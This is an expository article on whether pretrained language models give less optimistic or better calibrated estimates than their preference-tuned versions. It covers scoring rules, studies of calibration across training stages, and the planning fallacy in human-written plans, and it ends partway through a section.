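# Are pretrained language models less optimistic than their preference-tuned versions? Plans, schedules and probability estimates compared

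## Pretrained and preference-tuned checkpoints, and what makes an estimate optimistic

A large language model has at least two usable forms. Developers first train it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of text, which produces the pretrained checkpoint, or base model. They then train that checkpoint to answer requests as a helpful assistant would. This second phase, called post-training, relies heavily on human judgements about which of two replies is better. Anyone who asks a chatbot for a forecast or a project plan is using the post-trained model. The question is whether it gives more optimistic estimates than the base model would have given, and if so, whether the training on human preferences is the cause.

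*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026), a set of probability questions for language models, describes a neighbourhood clothing store whose owner is thinking of selling online. The owner has basic computer skills but has never run an online shop, and a few regular customers have asked about ordering that way. Suppose the owner gives this description to both a pretrained checkpoint and its preference-tuned version, and asks each how long the project will take and how likely it is to succeed.

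Asked for a schedule and a probability, the assistant will write something like "six to eight weeks" and "about 70%". The base model may not answer, because it only continues text, and a plausible continuation of a question is another question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on post-training, gives the example of "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might follow with the same question about Germany. An unfinished sentence works better. Given "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida and internet gambling law. To get an estimate from a base model, one therefore writes the start of a document in which the estimate would naturally come next.

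### What each stage of training rewards

In pretraining, the model pays a penalty at every position in the text. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), a paper on error detection in language models, writes the total as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model's predicted distribution, $x$ the context and $y_t$ the token that actually came next. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, it pays 0.69; if it gave 0.01, it pays 4.6. Where a phrase continues one way 70% of the time and another way 30% of the time, the cheapest policy is to assign exactly 70% and 30%. This is why people expect base models to have honest probabilities. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, put the argument in terms of easy wins: if a model were 70% confident on some class of questions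 and right on only 60% of them, shaving its confidence there would lower its loss, and training should already have found so simple an improvement.

But the pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts text, and only indirectly how well it predicts the world. If people publish six-week plans more often than projects take six weeks, a model that predicts plans perfectly will also produce six-week plans too often.

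Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), uses the same loss as pretraining but different data. Developers train the model on example requests paired with good replies and compute the loss only on the replies, so the model learns to imitate whoever wrote them. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that became the template for later assistants, used about 10,000 such examples, mostly written by people. Tülu 3, a fully open recipe from 2024, used about a million, mostly generated by other models, according to Lambert.

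Preference tuning changes the objective itself. The classic version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes how the company did it: labelers compared outputs, a second model (the reward model) learned to predict which output they would prefer, and the language model then trained to score well with the reward model. The usual reward model gives each reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and treats the chance that a rater prefers one reply to another as a function of the difference:

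$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The language model $\pi$ then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term penalizes the model for moving away from its starting version, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and a larger $\beta$ increases the penalty. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same goal but trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

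A rater comparing two plans for the online shop can tell which is clearer, more complete or more encouraging, but nobody yet knows how long the shop will take. The reward therefore reflects accuracy about the future only as far as the rater can guess at it, which is why preference-tuned models are suspected of optimism. This is only a suspicion, because the formula contains no bonus for good news, and raters who distrusted rosy plans would train a model to give more cautious estimates.

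A newer stage, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, rewards the model for correct results, mostly in mathematics and code. Modern assistants go through all of these stages, often several times, so preference tuning is now only one of many parts of their training. Lambert describes 2026 recipes in which developers train around ten specialist models and then distil them into one.

Base models can also be trained on instruction data before post-training begins. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents an unusually open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The team pretrained it on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion more in a "midtraining" stage that included instruction data and worked reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. They then extended it to longer documents and applied instruction tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Because the team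 released checkpoints from every stage, researchers can study preference tuning in particular by comparing the model just before that stage with the model just after it. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would measure the combined effect of every stage between them.

### The logic of the comparison

A base model and the assistant that developers made from it are a matched pair, with the same architecture and pretraining text but different later training. If only the assistant is optimistic, something in post-training caused it, probably rewards for pleasing answers. If both checkpoints are equally optimistic, the cause predates post-training. The model may have learned optimism from the pretraining text, since people tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take (the planning fallacy), or it may simply lack knowledge of how such projects turn out. Post-training could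 also increase or reduce optimism that the base model already had.

The comparison assumes that both checkpoints answered the same question, which is hard to arrange when one of them does not follow instructions, a problem discussed later. It also needs a measure of optimism, which the standard measures of forecasting quality do not provide.

### Calibration and proper scoring rules

A forecaster is calibrated if, of the things it gives 70%, 70% happen. For a forecast $\hat p$ and an outcome $y$ that is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not, this means

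$$P(y = 1 \mid \hat p = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

Calibration is separate from accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that always reports 0.7 confidence and is right 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

The commonest summary is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts $N$ forecasts into $M$ bins by their size, and in each bin $B_m$ takes the gap between the average forecast and the share of events that happened:

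$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{freq}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

The result depends on the choice of bins. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an early study of calibration at the AI company Anthropic, used ten bins with equal numbers of forecasts, while others use bins of equal width. Uninformative forecasts can also get a perfect score. If 40% of new online shops succeed, a model that gives every shop a 40% chance has an ECE of zero, but the owner of the clothing store learns nothing about this particular shop.

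The Brier score is harder to game. It is the mean squared distance between forecasts and outcomes:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Suppose an event's true probability is $q$ and the forecast is $p$. The expected score is then

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when $p = q$. A scoring rule is proper if reporting the honest probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if any other report gives a worse one. The logarithmic penalty used in pretraining is also strictly proper, but a rater's preference is not a proper scoring rule.

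*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the general result that any strictly proper score splits into a calibration part and a refinement part. For the Brier score, these parts are the averages of the two terms above, where $q$ is now the observed frequency among events given the same forecast. The refinement part shrinks as the forecaster gets better at separating likely successes from likely failures.

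### Signed error, and why overconfidence is not optimism

Squares and absolute values throw away direction. As Cho and Koshiyama point out, a model with an ECE of 5 could be uniformly optimistic, uniformly pessimistic or neither. To recover the direction, code success as 1 and average the errors with their signs on:

$$\text{signed error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i - y_i)$$

A positive value means optimism. Each forecast has to be coded as the probability of the desirable outcome, however the question is worded, so a 20% forecast for "will fail" is entered as 80% for success.

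For schedules, with $\hat t$ the estimated and $t$ the actual duration, the natural measure is a logarithm:

$$\text{log error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\frac{\hat t_i}{t_i}$$

A negative value means the estimate was optimistic, or too short. Estimating three weeks for a job that takes six gives −0.69, and estimating twelve gives +0.69, so halving and doubling cancel out. Plain ratios would not cancel, because 0.5 and 2 average to 1.25 instead of 1. The same formula works for budgets.

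Suppose model A gives 100 projects a 90% chance of success and another 100 a 90% chance of failure, and is right 70% of the time on each set. It is overconfident by 20 points. But it overrates success by 20 points on the first set and underrates it by the same amount on the second, so its average signed error is zero. For the same projects, model B also gives the first set a 90% chance of success, but it gives the second set a 50% chance, and only 30 of those 100 succeed.

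| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of success, first set (70 of 100 succeed) | 90% | 90% |
| Forecast of success, second set (30 of 100 succeed) | 10% | 50% |
| Expected calibration error | 20 points | 20 points |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Signed error | 0 | +20 points |

By the two standard scores the models are identical, and no better on the Brier score than a coin. Only B is optimistic.

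The difference also matters when correcting the estimates. A common fix for overconfidence is to raise the temperature setting, which flattens the model's probabilities and, with two possible outcomes, pulls them towards 50%. A temperature of about 2.6 turns A's 90% into 70% and its 10% into 30%, which are the correct values. It also corrects B on the first set, but leaves B's estimates on the second set at 50%, still 20 points too high. Kadavath and colleagues found that models after RLHF looked miscalibrated and that a simple temperature adjustment made them fairly well calibrated on several evaluations. This isn't evidence about optimism in either direction, because their test questions were of the kind "Who was the first president of the United States?", where nobody is hoping for a particular answer.

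A third error, over-claiming, is easy to mistake for optimism. A model over-claims when it puts too high a probability on whichever outcome the question names, such as 60% when asked whether the shop will succeed and 60% when asked whether it will fail. Asking both questions appeals to researchers because they don't need to know how the project turned out. A sum above 100% shows over-claiming, but it isn't by itself evidence of optimism, and an optimistic model that gives 90% to success and 10% to failure would pass the check.

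When a pretrained checkpoint and its preference-tuned version forecast the same projects, the difference between their average signed errors equals the average difference between their forecasts, because the outcomes cancel out. Researchers can therefore find out which checkpoint is more optimistic before any project has finished. To find out which is more realistic, they have to wait for the outcomes or use finished projects that are absent from both checkpoints' training data.

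### Three ways to read an estimate out of a model

To measure **token probability**, the researcher shows the model lettered options, say (A) the shop succeeds and (B) it fails, and reads from the output layer how much probability is assigned to each letter. The model doesn't have to write anything. Kadavath and colleagues found that large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in this format. The method is harder to use when the answer is a phrase, because the probability is split among wordings that might mean the same thing, such as "six weeks", "a month and a half" and "mid-March".

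A **verbal estimate** is a number the model writes, such as "70%" or "three weeks". Users see this estimate, and most of them can't get any other kind. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that in instruction-tuned models, these numbers are sometimes better calibrated than the token probabilities.

To get a **sampled estimate**, the researcher has the model answer the same question many times with some randomness, groups the answers by meaning, and counts the answers in each group. If the shop succeeds in 80 of 100 continuations, the estimate is 80%. Nakkiran and colleagues used this method for open-ended questions and had a second language model group the answers. The method also suits schedules, because a hundred sampled durations give a median and a spread. It works on a base model that would never write "I am 80% sure".

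The three readings can disagree within a single model. Token probabilities may be well calibrated while written percentages are poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Pretraining acts directly on token probabilities, while preference tuning acts on whole replies, including any figures in them, so there is no reason to expect preference tuning to shift all three readings by the same amount. A researcher who takes token probabilities from the base model and written percentages from the assistant has changed both the model and the measurement method, and cannot tell which change moved the estimate.

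## The case that pretrained models give the more realistic probabilities

People who trust a base model's probabilities over an assistant's usually start by pointing out that the pretraining loss penalizes miscalibration, while the preference-tuning objective does not.

To see how large the penalty is, take a class of questions on which the model gives its favourite answer a probability $p$, and suppose that answer is right a fraction $q$ of the time. With all the other answers lumped together, the average log loss is

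$$-q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p)\;=\;H(q)+\left[q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\right]$$

Here $H(q)$ is the expected loss of a calibrated model. The bracketed term is the extra loss from miscalibration, which is zero only when $p=q$. A model that is 70% confident and right 60% of the time has an extra loss of 0.023 per question. If it were 95% confident on the same questions, the extra loss would be 0.56, about 25 times as much. Training can therefore lower the loss a lot by removing gross overconfidence.

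Now put a mildly uncertain model through preference tuning. The objective described earlier (reward minus $\beta$ times the distance from the starting model) has a known optimum:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model gives answer A 60% and answer B 40%, and raters also prefer A 60% of the time. In the reward model's formula, a 60% preference corresponds to a reward gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.405. With $\beta=0.1$, optimal tuning multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^{4.05}$, about 58. This raises the odds from 1.5 to about 86, and the probability of A from 60% to 98.9%.

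Neither the raters nor the model in this example favours confidence or good news. They are equally unsure, yet the objective turns their two mild leanings into near-certainty. Real training may not reach the optimum, and a larger $\beta$ weakens the effect (with $\beta=1$ the probability is 69%). But the objective does not reward 60% for being the correct probability.

### From predicting tokens to calibrated answers

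This argument has a gap, because the pretraining loss applies to tokens, while the owner of the clothing store wants a probability for an answer, which the model could phrase in hundreds of ways. A model might give good probabilities for the next token and poor ones for the meaning of the whole answer. Nakkiran and colleagues try to fill this gap in three steps, but fully prove only one.

They work with sampled estimates, and take the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. They then consider a family of simple corrections. Each one looks at the confidence $c$ and multiplies the probability of every string in the largest group by the same factor $e^{\tau(c)}$, then rescales so that everything sums to one:

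$$c'=\frac{c\,e^{\tau}}{c\,e^{\tau}+1-c}$$

Setting $\tau=-0.44$ wherever the confidence is 70% reduces it to 60%. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such correction would lower its loss. The theorem holds for any model and any way of grouping answers.

The second step is to assume that pretraining has already made every such improvement that is easy for the model to learn. They call this assumption plausible because it is weak. It requires only that no easily learned improvements remain, not that the model be the best possible predictor of text. Earlier theoretical work supports a version of the assumption, but nobody has proved it for large language models.

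A language model writes one token at a time, and the same answer can begin as "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital is Paris". To make "Paris" answers less likely overall, the model therefore has to adjust its probabilities starting with the first word. It can do that only if it can already predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed, though it doesn't need to predict which answer is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues show that if information about this distribution is available throughout the answer, a small addition to the network is enough to make the correction, so the correction is easy to learn.

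The theory predicts calibration only for models trained on a proper loss, answering questions of a kind well represented in their training text, when they can predict their own answers before starting to write. Nakkiran and colleagues give TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions that people commonly get wrong, as an example that falls outside this prediction. A model that has learned a popular misconception from its training text can be confidently wrong without contradicting the theory. This exception matters for project plans because the people who write them are often wrong in the same direction.

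### Testing the prediction

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on open models from families including Qwen, Mistral and Llama, with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K, at grade-school level, and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2) and two of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). Every prompt opened with five worked examples so that base models would answer in the right form. They drew 50 answers to each question, asking for one of three styles: a single word or phrase, a full sentence, or step-by-step reasoning followed by an answer (chain of thought).

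Almost all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Neither size nor accuracy made a visible difference. Weak models were about as calibrated as strong ones because they spread their answers more widely on questions they couldn't answer. Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

One comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of preference tuning. It covers the base model Mistral-7B, a version with instruction tuning only, and a version with instruction tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. A proper-loss account would lead us to expect this, since instruction tuning uses the same loss as pretraining and DPO does not. However, the comparison covers only one model family, at 7 billion parameters, and the theory doesn't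 imply that preference tuning must harm calibration, only that good calibration is no longer guaranteed. The theory is therefore consistent with the studies, discussed later, in which preference tuning did no harm.

Chain of thought made base models miscalibrated too, leaving them underconfident on mathematics problems. If 30 of 50 chains reach the right answer and the other 20 reach various wrong ones, the model's confidence is 60%, but its most common answer is right nearly every time. Tuned models were also underconfident with chain of thought on GSM8K, but overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2.

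This fits the condition about a model predicting its own answers, because a model that must work through a problem can't predict its final answer at the first word. To check this, Nakkiran and colleagues trained a small add-on for each of five Qwen2.5 base models to produce the model's distribution of final answers directly from the question. The models were well calibrated where the add-on learned this easily and poorly calibrated where it failed, which was mostly in the chain-of-thought setting.

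This restriction is serious for anyone who wants schedules from a base model. A good estimate for the online shop would add up the time for each step, such as choosing software, photographing stock and setting up payments. Working through the steps may make the estimate more accurate, but the theoretical reason to trust the model's probabilities no longer applies when it does so.

### What early measurements found

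The best-known evidence is a pair of plots in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023). OpenAI tested GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, before and after post-training, using the probabilities the model assigned to the answer letters. The pretrained model's expected calibration error was 0.007, meaning its confidence differed from its accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. After post-training, the error was 0.074, or about seven percentage points.

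Developers have not kept up the practice of publishing calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Olmo 3, and found no calibration figures in any of them. The most quoted before-and-after comparison of a commercial model, GPT-4's, is therefore several generations old, and outsiders can't repeat it on current models unless the developer releases the pretrained checkpoint.

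A year before the GPT-4 report, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found much the same thing, along with a partial remedy. Their base models' calibration on multiple-choice questions improved with size, up to the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters. Nakkiran and colleagues found no such improvement, but they measured sampled answers. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced one of the options with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration got noticeably worse, and even the largest model was biased against choosing it.

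In a quick additional experiment, they tried the temperature adjustment mentioned earlier on an RLHF version of the model. Dividing all the scores behind the probabilities by the same temperature, 2.5, largely fixed the calibration on three evaluations.

The arithmetic for two options is short. Let the model's raw scores (logits) for them differ by 5. The probability of the favoured option is then

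$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-5}}=99.3\%$$

Dividing a gap of 5 by 2.5 reduces it to 2, which lowers the probability to 88.1%. Dividing a gap of 1 by 2.5 lowers the probability from 73.1% to 59.9%. The order of the options stays the same, so the model's accuracy when it picks its top answer doesn't change. If one temperature setting corrects the probabilities on several tests, the tuned model must have kept most of the information about which answers were uncertain, and preference tuning must only have exaggerated the gaps between options. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that changing the temperature can't correct.

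The example with two unsure raters shows when the repair should work. Tuning multiplied the model's log-odds for answer A by 11, from 0.405 to 4.46, so a temperature of 11 would restore the original 60% exactly. This works because the reward favored the same answer as the model, in proportion to the model's log-odds. If the reward model also gave a fixed bonus to encouraging answers, tuning would add a constant to the log-odds of every encouraging answer, regardless of its original probability. Dividing by a temperature would shrink that constant but not remove it.

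Adjusting the temperature can correct probabilities that are too extreme, but not probabilities that are shifted toward one outcome. Kadavath and colleagues' result suggests that the problem with their RLHF model was mostly that its probabilities were too extreme, at least on factual questions.

### Reward models that prefer stated confidence

The evidence so far concerns token probabilities or samples. Preference tuning could harm verbal estimates more directly if raters or reward models give higher scores for a confident tone. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* by giving reward models the same reply twice with different confidence scores attached.

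Leng and colleagues took a standard collection of prompts, each with a better and a worse reply. They made two versions of each reply by adding a line that stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 10, using a random number from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. The models they tested, including one trained with DPO, consistently scored the high-confidence version above the low-confidence one, even when the reply was the worse of the pair and low confidence would have been appropriate. The researchers note that preference datasets rarely contain explicit confidence scores. The reward models had probably learned to favour assertive wording and extended that preference to the numbers.

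They then changed the reward and trained again, which makes this more than a correlation. One method further trains the reward model to prefer high stated confidence on good replies and low stated confidence on bad ones. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the score as follows:

$$r=\hat r+2\,(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the reward for the reply with its confidence score removed, $\bar r$ is a running average of that reward, and $s$ is the stated confidence rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If a reply scores one point below average, its reward falls by 0.8 when the stated confidence is 9 out of 10 and rises by 0.6 when it is 2 out of 10.

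The results below are for Llama 3 8B answering CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, without reasoning first. Leng and colleagues used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm, for the RLHF step.

| Training | Calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 0.208 | 71.8% |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.173 | 76.4% |
| PPO with requests for confidence, original reward model | 0.222 | 77.5% |
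| PPO with requests for confidence, corrected reward model | 0.121 | 77.1% |
| PPO with adjusted reward formula | 0.046 | 77.0% |

The third and fourth rows are the cleanest comparison because both models practised stating their confidence during training and only the reward model differed. Correcting the reward model cut the calibration error by nearly half while barely reducing accuracy, which is good evidence that the reward caused much of the overconfidence.

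The evidence that ordinary preference tuning makes written confidence worse is weaker than Leng and colleagues' summary suggests. They write that standard PPO degraded calibration, but in their table the error fell from 0.208 to 0.173. Across GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and the science test SciQ, with two models and two prompting styles, standard PPO raised the error in six of twelve comparisons and lowered it in the other six, sometimes by very little. Accuracy accounts for some of this. Assuming the Llama models were overconfident at every level, their average stated confidence on CommonsenseQA rose from about 93% to about 94% after tuning, while their accuracy rose by nearly five points.

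The adjusted formula isn't a proper scoring rule either. It is linear in the stated confidence, so the model maximizes its expected reward by claiming 10 out of 10 for a reply it expects to score above average and 0 for one it expects to score below average. It still produced the lowest calibration error in the table, so a reward that penalizes confident bad answers can help without being strictly proper, at least over a training run of this length. Since the comparisons start from an instruction-tuned model, they don't show how the pretrained model would have done.

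### Confident errors from base model to final assistant

Few studies have measured the same model at every stage of post-training. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, did so in September 2026, using the openly released checkpoints of Tülu 3, which starts from Llama 3.1 8B. They asked each checkpoint 22,267 factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, a collection weighted towards obscure people and things. They counted a confident error whenever the answer was wrong and the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95:

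$$\bar p=\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_t\Big)^{1/T}\ge 0.95$$

In the table, a confident answer is any answer that reaches this threshold, right or wrong.

| Checkpoint | Confident answers, share of all questions | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 7% | 63 | 4% |
| After instruction tuning | 14% | 258 | 8% |
| After DPO | 24% | 621 | 12% |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 28% | 852 | 13% |

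At the same threshold, an answer from the final model was about three times as likely to be wrong (last column). The number of confident errors grew more than thirteenfold, but this exaggerates the loss of reliability because the later checkpoints also gave many more confident correct answers.

Even those percentages should be read with caution, because the geometric mean of the token probabilities is not the probability of the whole answer. Three tokens with a probability of 0.95 each make an answer with a probability of 0.86, so a calibrated model could be wrong on up to 14% of three-token answers at the threshold. The evidence against the later checkpoints is the trend across stages. Their uncertainty about the first word of the answer fell at every stage, from the equivalent of about 38 equally likely words to about 7. As its answers become more concentrated, a calibrated model should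 make fewer mistakes among its most confident ones, but these models made more.

Preference tuning with DPO accounts for 46% of the increase in confident errors, more than any other stage. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks accounts for 29% and instruction tuning for 25%, so more than half the increase came from stages that did not use preference comparisons.

Checkable tasks contribute because their reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, isn't a proper score for probabilities. A model that gives A a 60% chance and B a 40% chance earns 0.52 on average if it answers in those proportions, and 0.60 if it always answers A, so the reward favours putting all the probability on A. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point to a related incentive in most benchmarks, which give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores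 higher on average than admitting ignorance.

Instruction tuning is harder to explain with the proper-loss account. In Nakkiran and colleagues' Mistral comparison it did little damage to calibration, yet here it quadrupled the number of confident errors. Huang and colleagues attribute the errors to the loss, which rewards the model for putting all its probability on the one correct token. That can't be the whole explanation, because pretraining rewards the same thing at every position and leaves base models calibrated.

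The difference more likely comes from the data. In pretraining, similar contexts continue in many different ways, which keeps the probabilities spread out. Instruction datasets are far smaller, usually have one reply per request, and contain many fluent replies that show no hesitation. Nakkiran and colleagues' guarantee applies to the distribution a model was trained on, and even a million such replies don't represent obscure trivia well.

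Huang and colleagues also followed a Mistral lineage, with quite different results. The base model made 186 confident errors, the instruction-tuned model 13 and the DPO model 655. They attribute the dip to longer answers. The instruction-tuned model wrote whole sentences, and ordinary uncertainty about words like "the" and "official" pulled the average below 0.95. The DPO model's answers ran to 30 or 40 tokens, so these three checkpoints can't be compared fairly on this measure. In Tülu 3, answers stayed at about three tokens throughout.

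A wider comparison covered five matched pairs of base and tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Post-training made confident errors 10 to 35 times as common and raised the calibration error from 0.02–0.10 to 0.26–0.40. The chat format caused part of the increase, but when Huang and colleagues removed it in three model families, the tuned models still made at least four times as many confident errors as the base models.

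The direction of these results is credible, but the exact numbers are not very reliable. For Llama 3.1 8B, the paper reports 38 confident errors for the base model in its main table, 63 in the stage-by-stage table, and 23 in a breakdown by dataset. Post-training lowers that model's accuracy from 55% to 46% in the main table but raises it on both datasets in the breakdown. The paper is a recent preprint, and other researchers will need to repeat the counts before anyone relies on a figure like "35 times".

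When Huang and colleagues drew ten more answers to the questions that had produced confident errors, the tuned models usually repeated the same wrong name. In base models, the spread of sampled answers separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.78, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In tuned models the score was 0.51. Temperature repair depends on the model being less sure of its wrong answers than of its right ones. At 0.51 that difference is almost gone, so the repair can do little for the tuned models. Kadavath and colleagues had warned about this situation.

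Huang and colleagues also tried to prevent the damage by changing the training objective. The DPO loss for a single preference pair always falls further if the model widens the gap between the preferred reply and the other one, so they capped the gap and set the cap lower where the starting model was unsure. Over eight passes through the preference data, ordinary DPO raised the confident errors of a Mistral model to 2,409, while the capped version ended with 1,559 and kept its accuracy. After a single pass, however, the two differed by only 2% (1,630 against 1,591). The unbounded gap therefore seems to explain the damage from overtraining on preferences, but much less of the damage from a single pass.

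### Overconfidence about trivia and optimism about projects

All these studies measured unsigned error, on questions where nobody hopes for a particular answer. They are therefore strong evidence only that base models are less overconfident on factual questions. To conclude that base models are also less optimistic, we would have to assume that raters or reward models score welcome predictions higher, which none of these studies tested.

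The mechanism alone would produce errors in both directions. Suppose preference tuning multiplies the log-odds by 2.5, the factor that Kadavath and colleagues had to undo. If the base model gives one shop a 60% chance of success and another 40%, the assistant would give them 73% and 27%, making it more pessimistic than the base model about the second shop.

Stretching could still look like optimism in an experiment that tests only projects to which the base model gives a better than even chance of success, because it would raise every forecast. Adding an equal number of projects with poor prospects would separate the two explanations, since the average difference between the checkpoints would then remain only if the tuned model were actually biased towards good outcomes.

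## The case that the optimism is already there after pretraining

Pretraining teaches a model calibrated probabilities for what comes next in a document. For trivia, those are nearly the same as calibrated probabilities about the world, because most documents that name the American president in 2006 name the right one. But in a project plan, the date after "We expect to launch the online shop by" is the planner's estimate from before the work began, and usually nobody goes back to replace it with the date the shop opened.

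People who think base models are already optimistic start from this difference. Let $q_{\text{text}}$ be how often a shop like this one launches on time according to the documents that resemble the prompt, and let $q_{\text{world}}$ be how often such shops really do. The error in a model's forecast $\hat p$ then has two parts:

$$\hat p-q_{\text{world}}=(\hat p-q_{\text{text}})+(q_{\text{text}}-q_{\text{world}})$$

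Pretraining pushes the first bracketed term towards zero but doesn't affect the second. The studies that found base models well calibrated used factual questions, for which the second term is usually small.

### How far plans are from outcomes

In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) named the planning fallacy and proposed that it arises because most people plan from the details of their own project rather than from how similar projects turned out. They add up the time for each step, but a building is finished on time only if no materials arrive late, nobody strikes and the weather holds. With ten such possible mishaps, each independent and 5% likely, the chance of at least one is about 40%. People are bad at estimating this combined chance by intuition.

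Wishful thinking explains some of the error, but Kahneman and Tversky note that people often underestimate the time a project will take even when they are penalized for doing so. Their remedy is to ask how long similar projects usually take.

The best-known measurement is in Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*. They telephoned 37 psychology students who were finishing their honours theses and asked when each would hand it in. The students predicted an average of 33.9 days and took an average of 55.5. Those averages leave out four students who hadn't finished when the records stopped two semesters later, so the real gap was larger. Fewer than a third of the students finished by the date they had predicted. They had also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it could. These predictions averaged 48.6 days, and fewer than half of the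 students met their own worst-case date.

Students who expected to take longer still tended to take longer, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. A model trained on such predictions would learn which projects are slow, but would also learn to underestimate how long projects take on average. *Backward planning*, a later article on completion times, cites studies that found the same bias in personal, academic and work-related tasks.

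In *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2021) uses a wider definition, under which planners also underestimate costs and risks and overestimate benefits. In his records of 2,062 large capital projects, costs averaged 1.39 times the estimate, ranging from 1.24 times for roads to 1.96 times for dams. Rail projects delivered about two-thirds of their forecast benefits.

Flyvbjerg also argues that many of these estimates were deliberately too low. A consultant told him about asking an engineer why cost estimates always came out too low. The engineer replied that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built". Flyvbjerg expects this motive to matter most in large projects and honest optimism to matter most in small ones such as the online shop. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the figure in the document whatever the writer's reason for putting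 it there, so the loss is the same for both kinds of estimate.

### What a perfect text predictor would estimate

Suppose that 80% of the documents resembling a student's prompt give the planned 33.9 days and 20% give the actual 55.5. A model that predicts this text perfectly will, on average, say

$$0.8\times 33.9+0.2\times 55.5=38.2\ \text{days}$$

That is 31% too short. The median of a hundred samples would be 33.9 days, or 39% too short, because most samples would repeat the planned figure.

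More pretraining on the same mixture wouldn't help. If each figure is a single token, the perfect text predictor has an average loss of 0.50 at that position. A model with the weights reversed, 20% on the planned figure and 80% on the actual one, would average 51.2 days, which is much nearer the truth, but its loss would be 1.33. Training would therefore push its average back towards 38.2 days.

The 80% is invented for illustration, and the size of the error depends on it. The average would be within 10% of the truth only if no more than about a quarter of the documents gave the planned figure. A real corpus also contains late-delivery complaints, project post-mortems and a large literature on the planning fallacy, including the thesis study. So a base model may well have enough information for a realistic estimate. The number that fits after "The shop finally opened after" is the time it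 actually took, while the number that fits after "We expect the shop to take" is a forecast.

Buehler and colleagues found a similar pattern in students, who could describe how late they usually finished and still predict an early finish for the next assignment. The optimism disappeared only when the researchers made them connect their past experience to the new task. Even then, their predictions were no more accurate on average, because some were now too early and others too late. A model's estimates could likewise become less optimistic without becoming more accurate.

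### Planners and onlookers

This evidence is hard to apply to assistants because the planning fallacy concerns people's own tasks, while an assistant usually estimates someone else's.

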